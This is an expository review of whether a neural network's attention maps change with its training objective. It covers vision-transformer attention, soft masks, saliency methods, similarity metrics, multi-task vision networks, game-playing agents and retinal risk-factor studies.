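# Whether the image regions a neural network attends to depend on its task

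## What attention maps are and how a task can change them

An attention map shows how much weight a neural network gives to each region of an image while it computes an output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the image. To test whether the map depends on what the network has to output (its task, or objective) or only on the image, they can show the same image to a single architecture (a fixed arrangement of layers) under two different tasks and compare the maps.

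A network's attention maps sometimes differ visibly between tasks. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) drew a separate map for each prediction made from the same retinal photograph. In their wider sample, the maps for age mostly marked blood vessels, while the maps for gender most often marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Human gaze has had a reputation for depending on the task since the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded eye movements over one painting while viewers considered different questions. Eye tracking measures where a person looks, but quite different computations in a network can produce the same sort of heatmap. Interpreting a map therefore requires knowing which numbers it shows and where in the network a task could change them.

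### Patches, features and layers

Many of the maps in this literature come from the vision transformer, an architecture that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned projection turns into a vector of fixed length. The network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.

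The entries of such a vector are the patch's features. At first they describe little more than colour and texture. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, twelve in the base model, and each layer recomputes all of them. Attention is the step in each layer where the patches exchange information. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

The network processes one more vector alongside the patches, the summary token (called the class token in the literature), which doesn't represent any part of the image. It starts from a learned value and collects information from the patches layer by layer. The network then computes its answer from the token's final value. Including this token, the sequence has 197 positions.

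### Attention, step by step

The standard formula for attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper on machine translation. In each layer, three learned matrices turn the features at every position into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query is roughly like a search term in a library, the key like a catalogue entry and the value like the contents of the book.

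To update one position, the layer takes that position's query and computes its dot product with the key of every position. The result is one score per position. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The outcome is a set of positive weights that sum to one: the attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

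Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Dividing the scores by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to grow in magnitude as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

A small example shows how the query changes the attention weights. Suppose an image has three patches and d is 4, so √d is 2. One query has dot products of 4, 0 and 0 with the three keys, which give scaled scores of (2, 0, 0). Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/9.39, 1/9.39 and 1/9.39, or about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). A second query gives scaled scores of (0, 0, 2) and weights of about (0.11, 0.11, 0.79). The image and its keys are the same in both cases, but the change of query moves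 the brightest part of the attention map from the first patch to the third.

Suppose the patches' values are single numbers, 10, 20 and 30. The first query then produces an output of about 13.2 and the second about 26.8. Keeping the first query but reversing the values to 30, 20 and 10 also gives about 26.8, though the attention map stays the same. So a task can change what a network computes without changing its attention weights, and an unchanged map is weak evidence that the task made no difference.

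Real networks run several of these calculations side by side in each layer. Each one, called a head, has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and the layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to a single vector. The base vision transformer has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single image produces 144 tables of 197 × 197 attention weights, or about 5.6 million numbers.

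An attention map usually shows only the last layer's weights, and only the row for the summary token, because the network reads its answer from that token. This leaves 196 weights per head, one for each patch. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) plots one such map per head, and different heads attend to different objects or parts of objects. Averaging over heads can therefore hide these differences, as well as opposite shifts in two heads that cancel out.

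Another problem is that by the last layer a patch's vector no longer describes that patch alone, because eleven earlier rounds of attention have mixed in information from elsewhere. A method called attention rollout is meant to correct for this. The code published in Gosthipaty and Paul's *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (2022) averages the attention weights over heads, adds an identity matrix because each layer also carries its input forward unchanged, rescales the rows to sum to one, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. Gosthipaty and Paul say the resulting plots will differ with a model's training task and with its augmentation, the artificial variation of the training images. They don't measure how much each contributes, which matters because two published models seldom differ in the task alone.

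### Three kinds of map that share a name

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that divide a fixed total among the patches. Papers use "attention" for two other things.

One kind of attention map is a soft mask, a learned grid of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies the network's features position by position. *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (Liu, Johns and Davison, 2018) uses a sigmoid function to keep each value in that range. The values do not have to sum to one, so a high value at one position does not force lower values elsewhere. A mask of ones lets everything through, and a mask near zero everywhere blocks almost everything. A mask value of 0.79 passes 79% of a feature's strength at that position, regardless of the other values, while an attention weight of 0.79 leaves only 0.21 for the rest of the image. The paper's masks also have a separate value for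 each feature channel at each position, so showing a mask as a flat picture requires picking one channel or averaging over the channels.

The other is an attribution map, often called a saliency map, which an analyst computes from gradients or by altering the image and measuring how the output changes. The network doesn't need an attention step. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. It computes how strongly one output score responds to each feature map in the last convolutional layer. Then it adds up the feature maps, weighted by the score's average response to each, and sets negative totals to zero.

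For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Both maps come from the same network with the same features, and they differ only because the analyst asked about a different output. The choice of method also matters. On the same photograph, guided backpropagation, an older gradient technique, gave nearly identical pictures for the two animals. One could conclude from Grad-CAM that the regions depend on the output, and from guided backpropagation that they hardly do, even though the network is the same.

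Researchers sometimes use "attention map" and "saliency map" interchangeably. Poplin and colleagues, for example, produced their retinal heatmaps with a technique they call soft attention, and they describe the results as attention maps "also called saliency maps". Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, treats gradient-based saliency and attention weights as separate kinds of explanation, each with its own critics. She also reports that researchers still disagree on whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

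### Four routes from a task to a map

A task can enter a network at different points, and the point of entry limits what can change.

The most direct way to make attention depend on the task is to give each task its own masks. One shared network processes the image once, and a small module for each task produces soft masks over the shared features. This doesn't require queries or keys. The masks and the last layers differ between tasks, while the shared features of a given image are the same for all of them. Those features still depend on all the tasks, because training adjusts the shared network for all the outputs together. A mask for depth estimation might therefore look different if the network had been trained with a different second task.

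Separate training allows the most change. For example, one copy of an architecture is trained on age labels and another on blood pressure, and the two share only their design and their images. Their queries, keys, values and final readouts can all diverge, and so can features unrelated to the task. Two copies trained on the same labels from different random starting values will not end up with identical maps either, so any effect of the task has to be distinguished from this same-task variation.

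Fine-tuning starts both copies from the same pretrained network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues remove the layer that produced the pretraining labels, attach a new one with all its weights at zero, and continue training on the new task. If the whole network is trained, the queries, keys and values can all change, though they start from the same point and training is often short. Their run on a small set of pet photographs lasted 500 steps. Researchers often freeze the network instead and train only the new layer, which takes less compute. The attention weights for a given image then cannot differ between tasks, so a comparison of the maps would show perfect agreement by construction.

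Fine-tuning often uses larger images than pretraining. At 384 pixels a side, the grid grows from 14 × 14 to 24 × 24, so the attention maps from before and after fine-tuning need resizing before they can be compared.

The last way a task can change an attention map is through an instruction at run time. A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question, and produces text. Its learned parameters stay fixed from one question to the next, and the task arrives as part of the input. Vaswani and colleagues distinguish self-attention, where queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, from attention that takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another. A question can act in the second way, with its words supplying new queries that are compared with the same image keys and pick out different patches, as in the example with three patches. The values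 that the patches pass on need not change.

### Why some maps cannot respond to a question

Whether a question can affect an attention map depends on which part of the model the map comes from. Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors. A connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the text. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes the standard design as combining text and image only in the language model's layers.

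The encoder's output then depends only on the pixels and its own fixed parameters, not on the question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a photograph of a player with a racket and asked what type of surface it was and which game was being played. The floor is relevant to the first question and the player to the second. A standard encoder produces exactly the same attention weights for both, and would do so for any other question. An analyst who plots these weights and finds no effect of the question has only confirmed that the encoder doesn't receive it, and has learned nothing about how the model answers.

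Any effect has to appear later in the model. If each position in the language model can attend only to earlier ones, and the image comes before the question, even the image positions cannot receive information from the question. In that case, the only attention weights over the image that can vary with the question are those from the question and answer positions to the image positions.

Some recent designs remove this restriction. The 2025 encoder just mentioned takes the question as an extra input when it computes image features. Averaged over nine benchmarks, models built on it beat their conventional counterparts by 1.5 points at one billion parameters and 1.3 points at three billion. The encoder in *AdaLoop* (2026) runs one group of layers several times over the same image, and the question adjusts the features on each pass. Experiments are needed to determine whether the question changes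 these encoders' attention maps, and by how much.

### Putting a number on the difference

Two heatmaps side by side easily persuade readers, so the better studies report a quantitative measure. Four such measures recur in the literature, and they quantify somewhat different things.

Rank correlation compares the order of the patches in two maps. Das and colleagues scale both maps to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the 196 positions by weight and correlate the two lists of ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. With four patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 on one map and 2, 1, 3, 4 on the other, the result is 0.8. Ranks are useful because they don't depend on how peaked a map is. Doubling the scores in the earlier example from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) sharpens the weights from (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) to (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) but doesn't change their order. For comparison,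 maps from different people for the same question and image had an average rank correlation of 0.623. A drawback is that changes in order among a hundred nearly black background patches count as much as changes among the patches with the highest weights.

Overlap, or intersection over union, compares only the brightest patches of each map. It divides the number of patches that both maps keep by the number that at least one of them keeps. If each map keeps 20 patches and they have 10 in common, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The analyst must choose a cutoff. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that hold 60% of the attention when they compared maps with the outlines of objects. The cutoff also determines the score expected by chance. Two random selections of 20 patches out of 196 overlap by about 0.05, whereas two random selections of half the image overlap by about 0.33, so a score of 0.33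 is well above chance with the first cutoff and no better than chance with the second. Histogram intersection needs no cutoff. It adds up the smaller of the two weights at every patch, which gives 0.32 for the two maps of the three-patch example.

Entropy measures how widely the weight in a single map is spread. It is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the patches, where p is the weight of each patch. A map with all its weight on one patch has an entropy of 0 bits, and a map with its weight spread evenly over 196 patches has 7.6 bits. Both maps in the three-patch example have an entropy of 0.96 bits, although their bright patches are at opposite ends. Entropy can show that one task makes attention more diffuse than another, but it doesn't measure where the attention falls.

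Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) compares a map with the points where people's eyes rested (fixations). Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, define it as the average map value at the fixated points, after the map is shifted and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that the fixated points average one standard deviation above the map's mean. The three-patch map (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) rescales to about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). If every fixation falls on the first patch, the NSS is 1.41. If half fall on the first patch and half on the third, it is 0.35.

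Zero is a lenient baseline, though, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it contains. On a benchmark of 300 photographs, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a plain central blob scored 0.92, compared with 1.65 for a map made from one viewer's gaze. A network whose attention only favours the centre would therefore look fairly human by this measure, whatever its task.

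## One network with a separate attention map for each output

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups built networks that process an image once and then weight the resulting features separately for each task. This allows a clean comparison between tasks, because every attention map comes from the same image, shared layers and training run.

### Masks for segmentation and depth

Liu and colleagues called their design the Multi-Task Attention Network. In one test, it assigned every pixel in street photographs a category, such as sky or vehicle (segmentation), and estimated each pixel's distance from the camera (depth). A convolutional network computes the shared features in a series of blocks, and each task has its own small attention module at every block.

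In the first block, a module takes the shared features and passes them through 1 × 1 convolutions, which combine the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. A sigmoid function then turns the result into the task's soft mask a. The module multiplies this mask, entry by entry, with the block's shared features p:

â = a ⊙ p

Suppose a shared feature has a strength of 8 at some position. If the segmentation mask is 0.9 there and the depth mask is 0.2, segmentation receives 7.2 and depth receives 1.6. From the second block on, each task's module also receives that task's masked features from the previous block, so its later masks can build on its earlier ones.

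All the parts train together to minimise a weighted sum of two errors, L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where L₁ is the segmentation error and L₂ is the depth error. Each error adjusts its own task's masks, and both adjust the shared network. No term in the sum rewards differences between the masks. If every mask value became 1, the design would reduce to an ordinary network that splits only at its last layers.

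With equal weights on the two errors, the predicted regions had a mean overlap of 53.0% with the true ones, compared with 50.2% for a network of similar size that split only at the end. Task-specific masks may not account for all of this gain. When Liu and colleagues added the same modules to a network that did only segmentation, the overlap also rose, from 51.1% to 51.9%.

Liu and colleagues show pictures of the first block's masks and report much higher contrast in the depth masks than in the segmentation masks. They infer that segmentation can use nearly all the shared features, while depth needs a narrower selection. However, they scaled the colours of each picture to fit its own data. A mask with values from 0.45 to 0.55 can therefore look as stark as one with values from 0 to 1, so the pictures alone don't show which masks have higher contrast.

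### Face attributes and road safety

In *Attention Branch Network*, Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) gave each of 40 facial attributes its own attention map. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces with labels such as "pointy nose" and "wearing earring". One branch of the network produces a 14 × 14 map for each attribute and averages its values to make a first prediction of whether the attribute is present. The network also multiplies the shared features by each map to make its final prediction. Training penalises errors in both predictions, which pushes each map to have high values where the image contains evidence for its attribute.

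In the published examples, the bright areas of the maps fall on the mouth, eyes, beard or hair, depending on the attribute. The network's average accuracy was 91.07% with the maps and 90.69% without them, and accuracy improved on 27 of the 40 attributes. Fukui and colleagues also report that, in an experiment on car photographs, the maps for recognising the model differed from those for recognising the maker.

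*FARSA* (Song, Workman and colleagues, 2019), a system that rates road safety from street-level panoramas, uses simpler maps that don't depend on the image. Its tasks are to predict the overall safety rating and 23 details of the road, such as lane width. The shared network turns each panorama into a grid of 7 × 30 positions. Each task has 210 learned weights, one per position, which are the same for every panorama. Fixed weights can work here because Song and colleagues aligned each panorama with the heading used by the human rater, so a given position tends to show the same side of the road. For example, the map for dangerous objects on the driver's side concentrates on the left of the image.

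Adding attention maps to a network that only rated safety raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 43.3%. Training on the extra tasks without the maps gave 43.6%, and doing both gave 45.7%. This fits the idea that separate maps help when tasks compete for the same features, but the test set was only about a tenth of the 7,288 panoramas.

For all three systems, the evidence that maps differ between tasks is a selection of pictures. None of the three papers reports a rank correlation, an overlap or any other measure of how similar the maps are across tasks. Such a measure would have been easy to compute for the road-safety system, whose maps are 24 lists of 210 numbers. Without one, readers can't tell whether the driver-side map is typical or the most striking of the set.

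### Choosing actions and estimating future score

Research on game-playing agents went further, because researchers could alter an attention map and see how the game score changed. An actor-critic agent learns by trial and error. For each frame of the game, it outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come.

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of these outputs a soft mask. They called the agent Mask-Attention A3C, after the A3C training method. Shared layers extract features from an 80 × 80 greyscale frame, with a memory that preserves the spatial layout. The policy branch and the value branch then each compute their own features F and their own mask M, and multiply them:

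F′ = F · M

In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. In the published frames, the policy mask was high over the oxygen gauge when the agent chose to go up, and no longer high there once the gauge was full. The value mask showed nearly the reverse pattern, covering the whole gauge when there was plenty of oxygen and a smaller area as the oxygen and the estimated value fell.

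In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask was high around the player's character and then over the remaining cookies the character went on to collect. The value mask covered the whole screen at the start of the game and shrank as the cookies disappeared. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask marks what matters for the next action and the value mask marks the sources of future points.

They also pasted a picture of a full oxygen gauge into Seaquest frames where the oxygen was low. The policy mask was off the gauge in the next frame. The value mask did not cover the whole gauge until two frames later, when the submarine also stopped rising and began to descend. The two masks responded differently to the same change in the image, though this is a single example.

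The agent with both masks averaged 6,702 points in Seaquest, compared with 2,728 for the agent without masks and about 2,785 with either mask alone. Itaya and colleagues say this is because only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen. But they report the best of five training runs for each design, so a single run that happened to discover refilling could account for the whole difference. In Breakout, the agent with both masks scored slightly lower than the agent without masks (640 versus 662).

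### What happened when the mask was inverted

To test whether the marked regions mattered, Itaya and colleagues replaced the policy mask M with 1 − M during play. Regions that the mask had let through were now suppressed, and the reverse. These are the mean scores over 100 games for the agent with both masks:

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
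| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

Itaya and colleagues report that the agent's scores fell by between 93% and nearly 100% in all six games. The percentage means little for Fishing Derby, where scores can be negative, but the agent clearly played far worse there too.

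The result shows that the agent can't play with an inverted mask, but it is weaker evidence that the agent relied on the regions the mask had marked. During training, the layers after the mask only received features that were strong in some regions and weak in others. Inversion removes the strong features and amplifies the weak ones, so those layers receive input unlike anything in their training. They might fail on it even if the removed regions held little useful information.

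A mask with the value 0.9 everywhere, for example, contains no information about location. Its inverse is 0.1 everywhere, so all features would reach the next layer at a ninth of their usual strength, and the score could still collapse. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent did worse than random play, which also suggests that lost information wasn't the only cause. The unfamiliar input may have pushed the agent towards particular bad moves.

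The test also doesn't address the difference between the two masks. Itaya and colleagues inverted only the policy mask, and inverting the value mask wouldn't have affected the score, because a trained agent picks its actions from the policy alone. A more direct test would give the policy branch the value branch's mask and measure how much worse the agent plays.

### Attention heads that specialised in one output

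In Mask-Attention A3C, the designers decided which mask serves which output. An earlier agent, described in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), has no such assignment. It has four attention heads, whose queries come from the agent's memory of the game so far. One shared network takes the results from all four heads and produces both the policy and the value, so any head can influence either output.

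To find out what each output depended on, Mott and colleagues blurred one small spot of a frame at a time and measured the change. For the policy π, the effect of blurring the frame X into X′ is

S = ½ ‖π(X′) − π(X)‖²

and the formula for the value is analogous. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy was most sensitive to the area around the player's character, which matched the map of one head. The value was most sensitive to paths further ahead, which matched the map of another. Training had apparently divided the work between heads without any instruction to do so. This is better evidence for an effect of the objective than a pair of preassigned masks, but Mott and colleagues illustrate it with one game and don't count how often it happens.

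They also ran a gentler test than inversion, setting every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. The agent's score was 88% of its usual score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. This result is easier to interpret than the inversion result because the later layers still received something close to their usual input. The agent could mostly do without the regions with low weights, but the test doesn't show whether it needed all the regions with high weights.

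The maps in this agent also had to change during play. Mott and colleagues trained a version whose queries were learned but fixed, a little like the fixed weights of the road-safety system. Its median score across seven games was 275% of human performance, compared with 541% for the original, although it did much better than the original in Seaquest. An agent's objective stays the same throughout a game, so a map from a single frame reflects the situation at that moment as well as the objective.

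### Per-task maps in 2025 and 2026

The idea is still in use, often with attention weights in place of sigmoid masks. *DAMap* (2025), a system that builds detailed road maps, has an attention step that samples a limited number of points. All its tasks use the same points, but each task has its own weights for them, so the tasks can differ only in how much each point counts.

Some of the recent evidence is no stronger than the older pictures. *Enhancing Mamba Decoder with Bidirectional Interaction in Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2025) describes a "quantitative visual analysis" of attention patterns, but its argument rests on areas circled in white on heatmaps.

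In other systems, the designers choose the regions. *Mask-Guided Multi-Task Network for Face Attribute Recognition* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 40 CelebA attributes into eight groups, such as mouth, eyes and hair, and trained a separate network to predict a rectangular mask for each group from the positions of facial landmarks. The mouth mask covers the mouth because that was its training target, so it can't show where a network would look if it learned only from the attribute labels. The exact regions also didn't matter much. Shrinking the masks to 64% of their area lowered accuracy from 91.96% to 91.78%, and enlarging them to 144% lowered it to 91.90%.

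Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, let training determine the maps. Their network predicts 12 properties of a scene, such as the type of weather and the state of the road, and each has its own learned query over the same image features. They compared this with a version that averages over all positions. With one type of shared network, the 12 separate maps made almost no difference on the main test set, where the mean F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) was 0.9898 with attention and 0.9886 without. With another, smaller type, it was 0.9788 with attention and 0.9565 without. The published heatmaps cover only one task, the condition of the sky, so they can't be used to compare tasks.

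The most thorough measurements come from *MI-Hyper* (Ling, Kotp and colleagues, 2026), a system for microscope slides of tissue. A single slide can contain thousands of patches and be used for many tasks, such as naming the type of tumour or predicting a mutation. The system's hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, takes a written description of a task and generates one attention query and one classifier for use on every slide. The patch features are the same for all tasks, so any difference between two maps of a slide must come from the query.

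Ling and colleagues compared the queries for 63 tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. They worded each task's description in seven ways. Queries for different wordings of the same task had an average similarity of 0.992 (an angle of about 7 degrees), and queries for different tasks averaged 0.951 (about 18 degrees). The queries for diagnosing colon cancer and for predicting a mutation in the gene ATRX had a similarity of 0.848 (32 degrees).

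These numbers describe the queries and may understate how much the maps differ. If patches i and j have features gᵢ and gⱼ, their attention weights αᵢ and αⱼ under a query q satisfy

log(αᵢ/αⱼ) = q · (gᵢ − gⱼ)

A small change in the query's direction can greatly change the relative weights of two patches if they differ strongly in the direction of that change. The query's length also matters. If it doubles, the cosine similarity between the original and doubled queries is 1, but a patch that had three times the weight of another now has nine times the weight.

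Ling and colleagues therefore compared the maps themselves on 18 slides, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. Pairs of tasks with more different queries tended to have more different maps, with a rank correlation of 0.959 between query distance and map divergence. The correlation doesn't measure how large the differences were, and the baseline of seven wordings doesn't include same-task variation from retraining the system.

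They also swapped queries and classifiers between tasks, which the work on Atari games did not do. The four tasks were predicting mutations in two genes, each in bladder and uterine cancer. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50% is guessing. With the classifier fixed, the best and worst queries differed in AUC by an average of only 0.19 percentage points. With the query fixed, swapping classifiers changed the AUC by 5.13 points. For these tasks, then, almost all of the specialisation that affected the ranking was in the classifier, and the model could have used another task's attention map with little effect on its AUC. However, the four tasks are closely related, and the system predicts mutations poorly, with an average AUC of 54% over its 122 mutation tasks. Swapping queries between less similar tasks might have a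 larger effect.

### Separate maps are part of the design

Most of these systems give each task its own map, so it isn't surprising that the maps differ. Two mask modules initialized with different random values will produce different maps even before training. Differences between the maps therefore don't show that an ordinary network, without a mask for each task, would form separate maps.

Mott and colleagues' comparison agent provides limited evidence about ordinary networks. It had no attention step and computed the policy and the value from the same layers. In the Ms. Pac-Man frame they show, blurring the area around the character had the most effect on the agent's policy, while its value depended mainly on the score display. The two outputs relied on different parts of the image even though the network had no built-in separate maps. But this is an attribution map of a single frame,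 from a network trained on both objectives, so it doesn't show what the network would have learned from either objective alone.

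## The same architecture trained on different labels

Training a separate network on each set of labels can show whether ordinary networks, without a mask for each task, learn to weight different regions. Most examples come from medicine, where databases often pair one photograph of a patient with dozens of facts about them.

### Retinal photographs and seven risk factors

Poplin and colleagues trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina. The photographs came from 48,101 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, and 236,234 people in EyePACS, an American eye-screening service whose patients mostly have diabetes. The study's best-known results came from Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 22 million parameters. One version predicted both gender and smoking. Another predicted age, body mass index, blood pressure and HbA1c, a blood test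 that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. In UK Biobank, the age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the mean age every time.

Poplin and colleagues trained a separate, much smaller model for each prediction, all with the same architecture, and used these models only to draw the heatmaps. According to the supplement to their journal article, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), four convolutional layers reduce a photograph of 587 × 587 pixels to a grid of 73 × 73 positions, and another layer gives each position a single number. The attention map is this grid enlarged to the size of the photograph. The layer sizes imply that the features at each position describe a square of only about 30 × 30 pixels, so the small models work with local details, such as a stretch of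 blood vessel.

The maps therefore show, at most, where the small models found useful information. Inception-v3 may have used other regions. Lily Peng, one of the researchers, did not make this distinction when she presented the work to a wider audience in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (2018). She wrote that the team had "opened the 'black box'" and could see how the algorithm made its prediction.

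Three ophthalmologists then examined 100 maps for each risk factor and ticked the features that each map highlighted. They saw the maps in shuffled order and did not know which prediction each map was for. The table gives the percentage of maps on which they agreed that a feature was highlighted. The figures come from the 2017 preprint, not the journal article.

| Label | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific features |
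|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Gender | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The doctors could tick several features for one map, so the rows add up to more than 100%. "Nonspecific" covers maps that were evenly bright or that marked the circular border of the photograph.

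These ratings are better evidence than a few selected heatmaps, because the doctors judged a random sample without knowing the network's task. With 100 maps per label, sampling chance can explain differences of up to about 14 percentage points, so the vessel figures for age, smoking and systolic pressure are too close to tell apart. The 45-point gap between age and gender on the optic disc is far too large to be due to chance.

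However, the training photographs were not the same for every label. Only UK Biobank had data on blood pressure, body mass index and smoking, and only EyePACS had HbA1c. The HbA1c model learned from photographs of mostly diabetic patients, taken with several kinds of camera, while the blood pressure model learned from photographs of a relatively healthy group, taken with a single kind. The main contrasts remain when we compare only labels from the same source. Among the four labels found only in UK Biobank, the share of maps marking vessels ranges from 98% for systolic pressure to 1% for body mass index. Age and gender were available in both databases, and their maps differ in how often they mark the optic disc.

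The ratings also record only whether a map highlighted a structure, not how much of the total weight fell on it. Vessels branch across most of the retina, so a highlighted area would often include some wherever it fell. The doctors didn't tick vessels automatically, though, as the figure for body mass index shows. Poplin and colleagues also describe only one small model per label, so part of the difference between the age and gender maps could be variation that also occurs between models trained on the same label.

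### Do weak predictions explain diffuse maps?

A simple explanation for the table is that a network produces a focused map when it can predict the label well and a diffuse one when it can't. The results for body mass index and age fit this explanation. Inception-v3 predicted body mass index poorly, with an R² (the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for) of 0.13, and nearly all the maps for that label were nonspecific. It predicted age better, with an R² of 0.74 in UK Biobank, and those maps mostly marked vessels.

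Blood pressure fits this pattern less well. Systolic and diastolic pressure are the upper and lower numbers of the same reading, and Inception-v3 predicted them about equally well, with R² values of 0.36 and 0.32. But the doctors saw vessels on 98% of the systolic maps and only 29% of the diastolic ones. Peng's article mentions only that the algorithm paid more attention to vessels when predicting "blood pressure", which is true only of systolic pressure.

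HbA1c is an exception in the other direction. Its R² was only 0.09, but 78% of its maps marked vessels. R² values from different groups of patients are hard to compare, because they depend on how much a quantity varies within the group. Predicting from the photograph instead of guessing the mean reduced the average error by 17% for HbA1c and 18% for diastolic pressure. The two labels were about equally predictable by this measure, but their maps looked very different.

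These exceptions don't settle the matter because the accuracy figures are for Inception-v3, while smaller networks produced the maps. The preprint gives no accuracy for the small models. The one for diastolic pressure may have learned almost nothing, which would explain its shapeless map. Poplin and colleagues suggest instead that the information about diastolic pressure and body mass index is spread throughout the photograph, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

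Corbin and Lesage (2022) provide a clearer case in *Assessment of the predictive potential of cognitive scores from retinal images*. They used 25,737 retinal photographs from 14,711 participants in a long-term Canadian study of ageing, and trained a separate copy of EfficientNet, another convolutional network, for each label. All copies started from weights pretrained on everyday photographs and learned from the same 18,000 retinal images. One label was age, and another was a score for overall cognition, which combined tests of memory, speed, inhibition and executive function (the ability to plan and switch between tasks).

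Corbin and Lesage recorded which regions the maps highlighted on 100 random test images. For age, the maps marked the vessels in 89% of images and the optic disc in 1%. For cognition, they marked the optic disc in 94% and the vessels in none. The photographs alone explained 77.8% of the variation in age but only 9.3% of the variation in cognition. The cognition maps were consistent even though the network could barely predict cognition, but they also marked the background in 44% of images, compared with 2% for age.

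The label without a consistent map was APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Only 1.55% of the sample counted as carriers, and the network predicted carrier status no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.47 for single images. Its maps varied from person to person and highlighted no particular region, which Corbin and Lesage attribute to the failed prediction. A network that learns nothing about a label may well produce an unfocused map, but among labels it learns at least in part, accuracy seems to predict poorly how focused the map will be.

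The Canadian evidence is weaker than Poplin and colleagues' in one respect, because Corbin and Lesage don't mention hiding the task from whoever judged the maps. They also say they based their maps on the earlier study's method. If they followed it fully, their maps also came from small substitute models, not the networks whose accuracy they report.

Results from heart scans fit the simple explanation better. In *Multi-task Deep Learning of Myocardial Blood Flow and Cardiovascular Risk Traits*, Yeung, Benjamins and colleagues (2022) used diagrams that flatten the blood flow in the heart's main pumping chamber into a disc. They fine-tuned the last three layers of a pretrained network separately for each risk factor. The maps for sex, the best-predicted trait (AUC 0.81), centred on the tip of the heart, while those for smoking (0.71) and diabetes (0.65) were diffuse. But the test set had only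 93 patients, of whom 14 smoked and 15 had diabetes, and a single clinician judged the maps by eye. The diabetes model also used diagrams of the ratio of blood flow under stress to blood flow at rest, while the other two models used flow at rest.

### Related labels and unstable regions

Networks trained on different labels can also attend to the same region because the labels are related. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, for instance, so a network trained to predict systolic pressure could do fairly well by estimating age from the vessels. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility with retinal images of 3,000 people in Qatar and concluded that age and sex influence the prediction of other risk factors. The vessel maps for age and systolic pressure may therefore partly reflect the same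 information.

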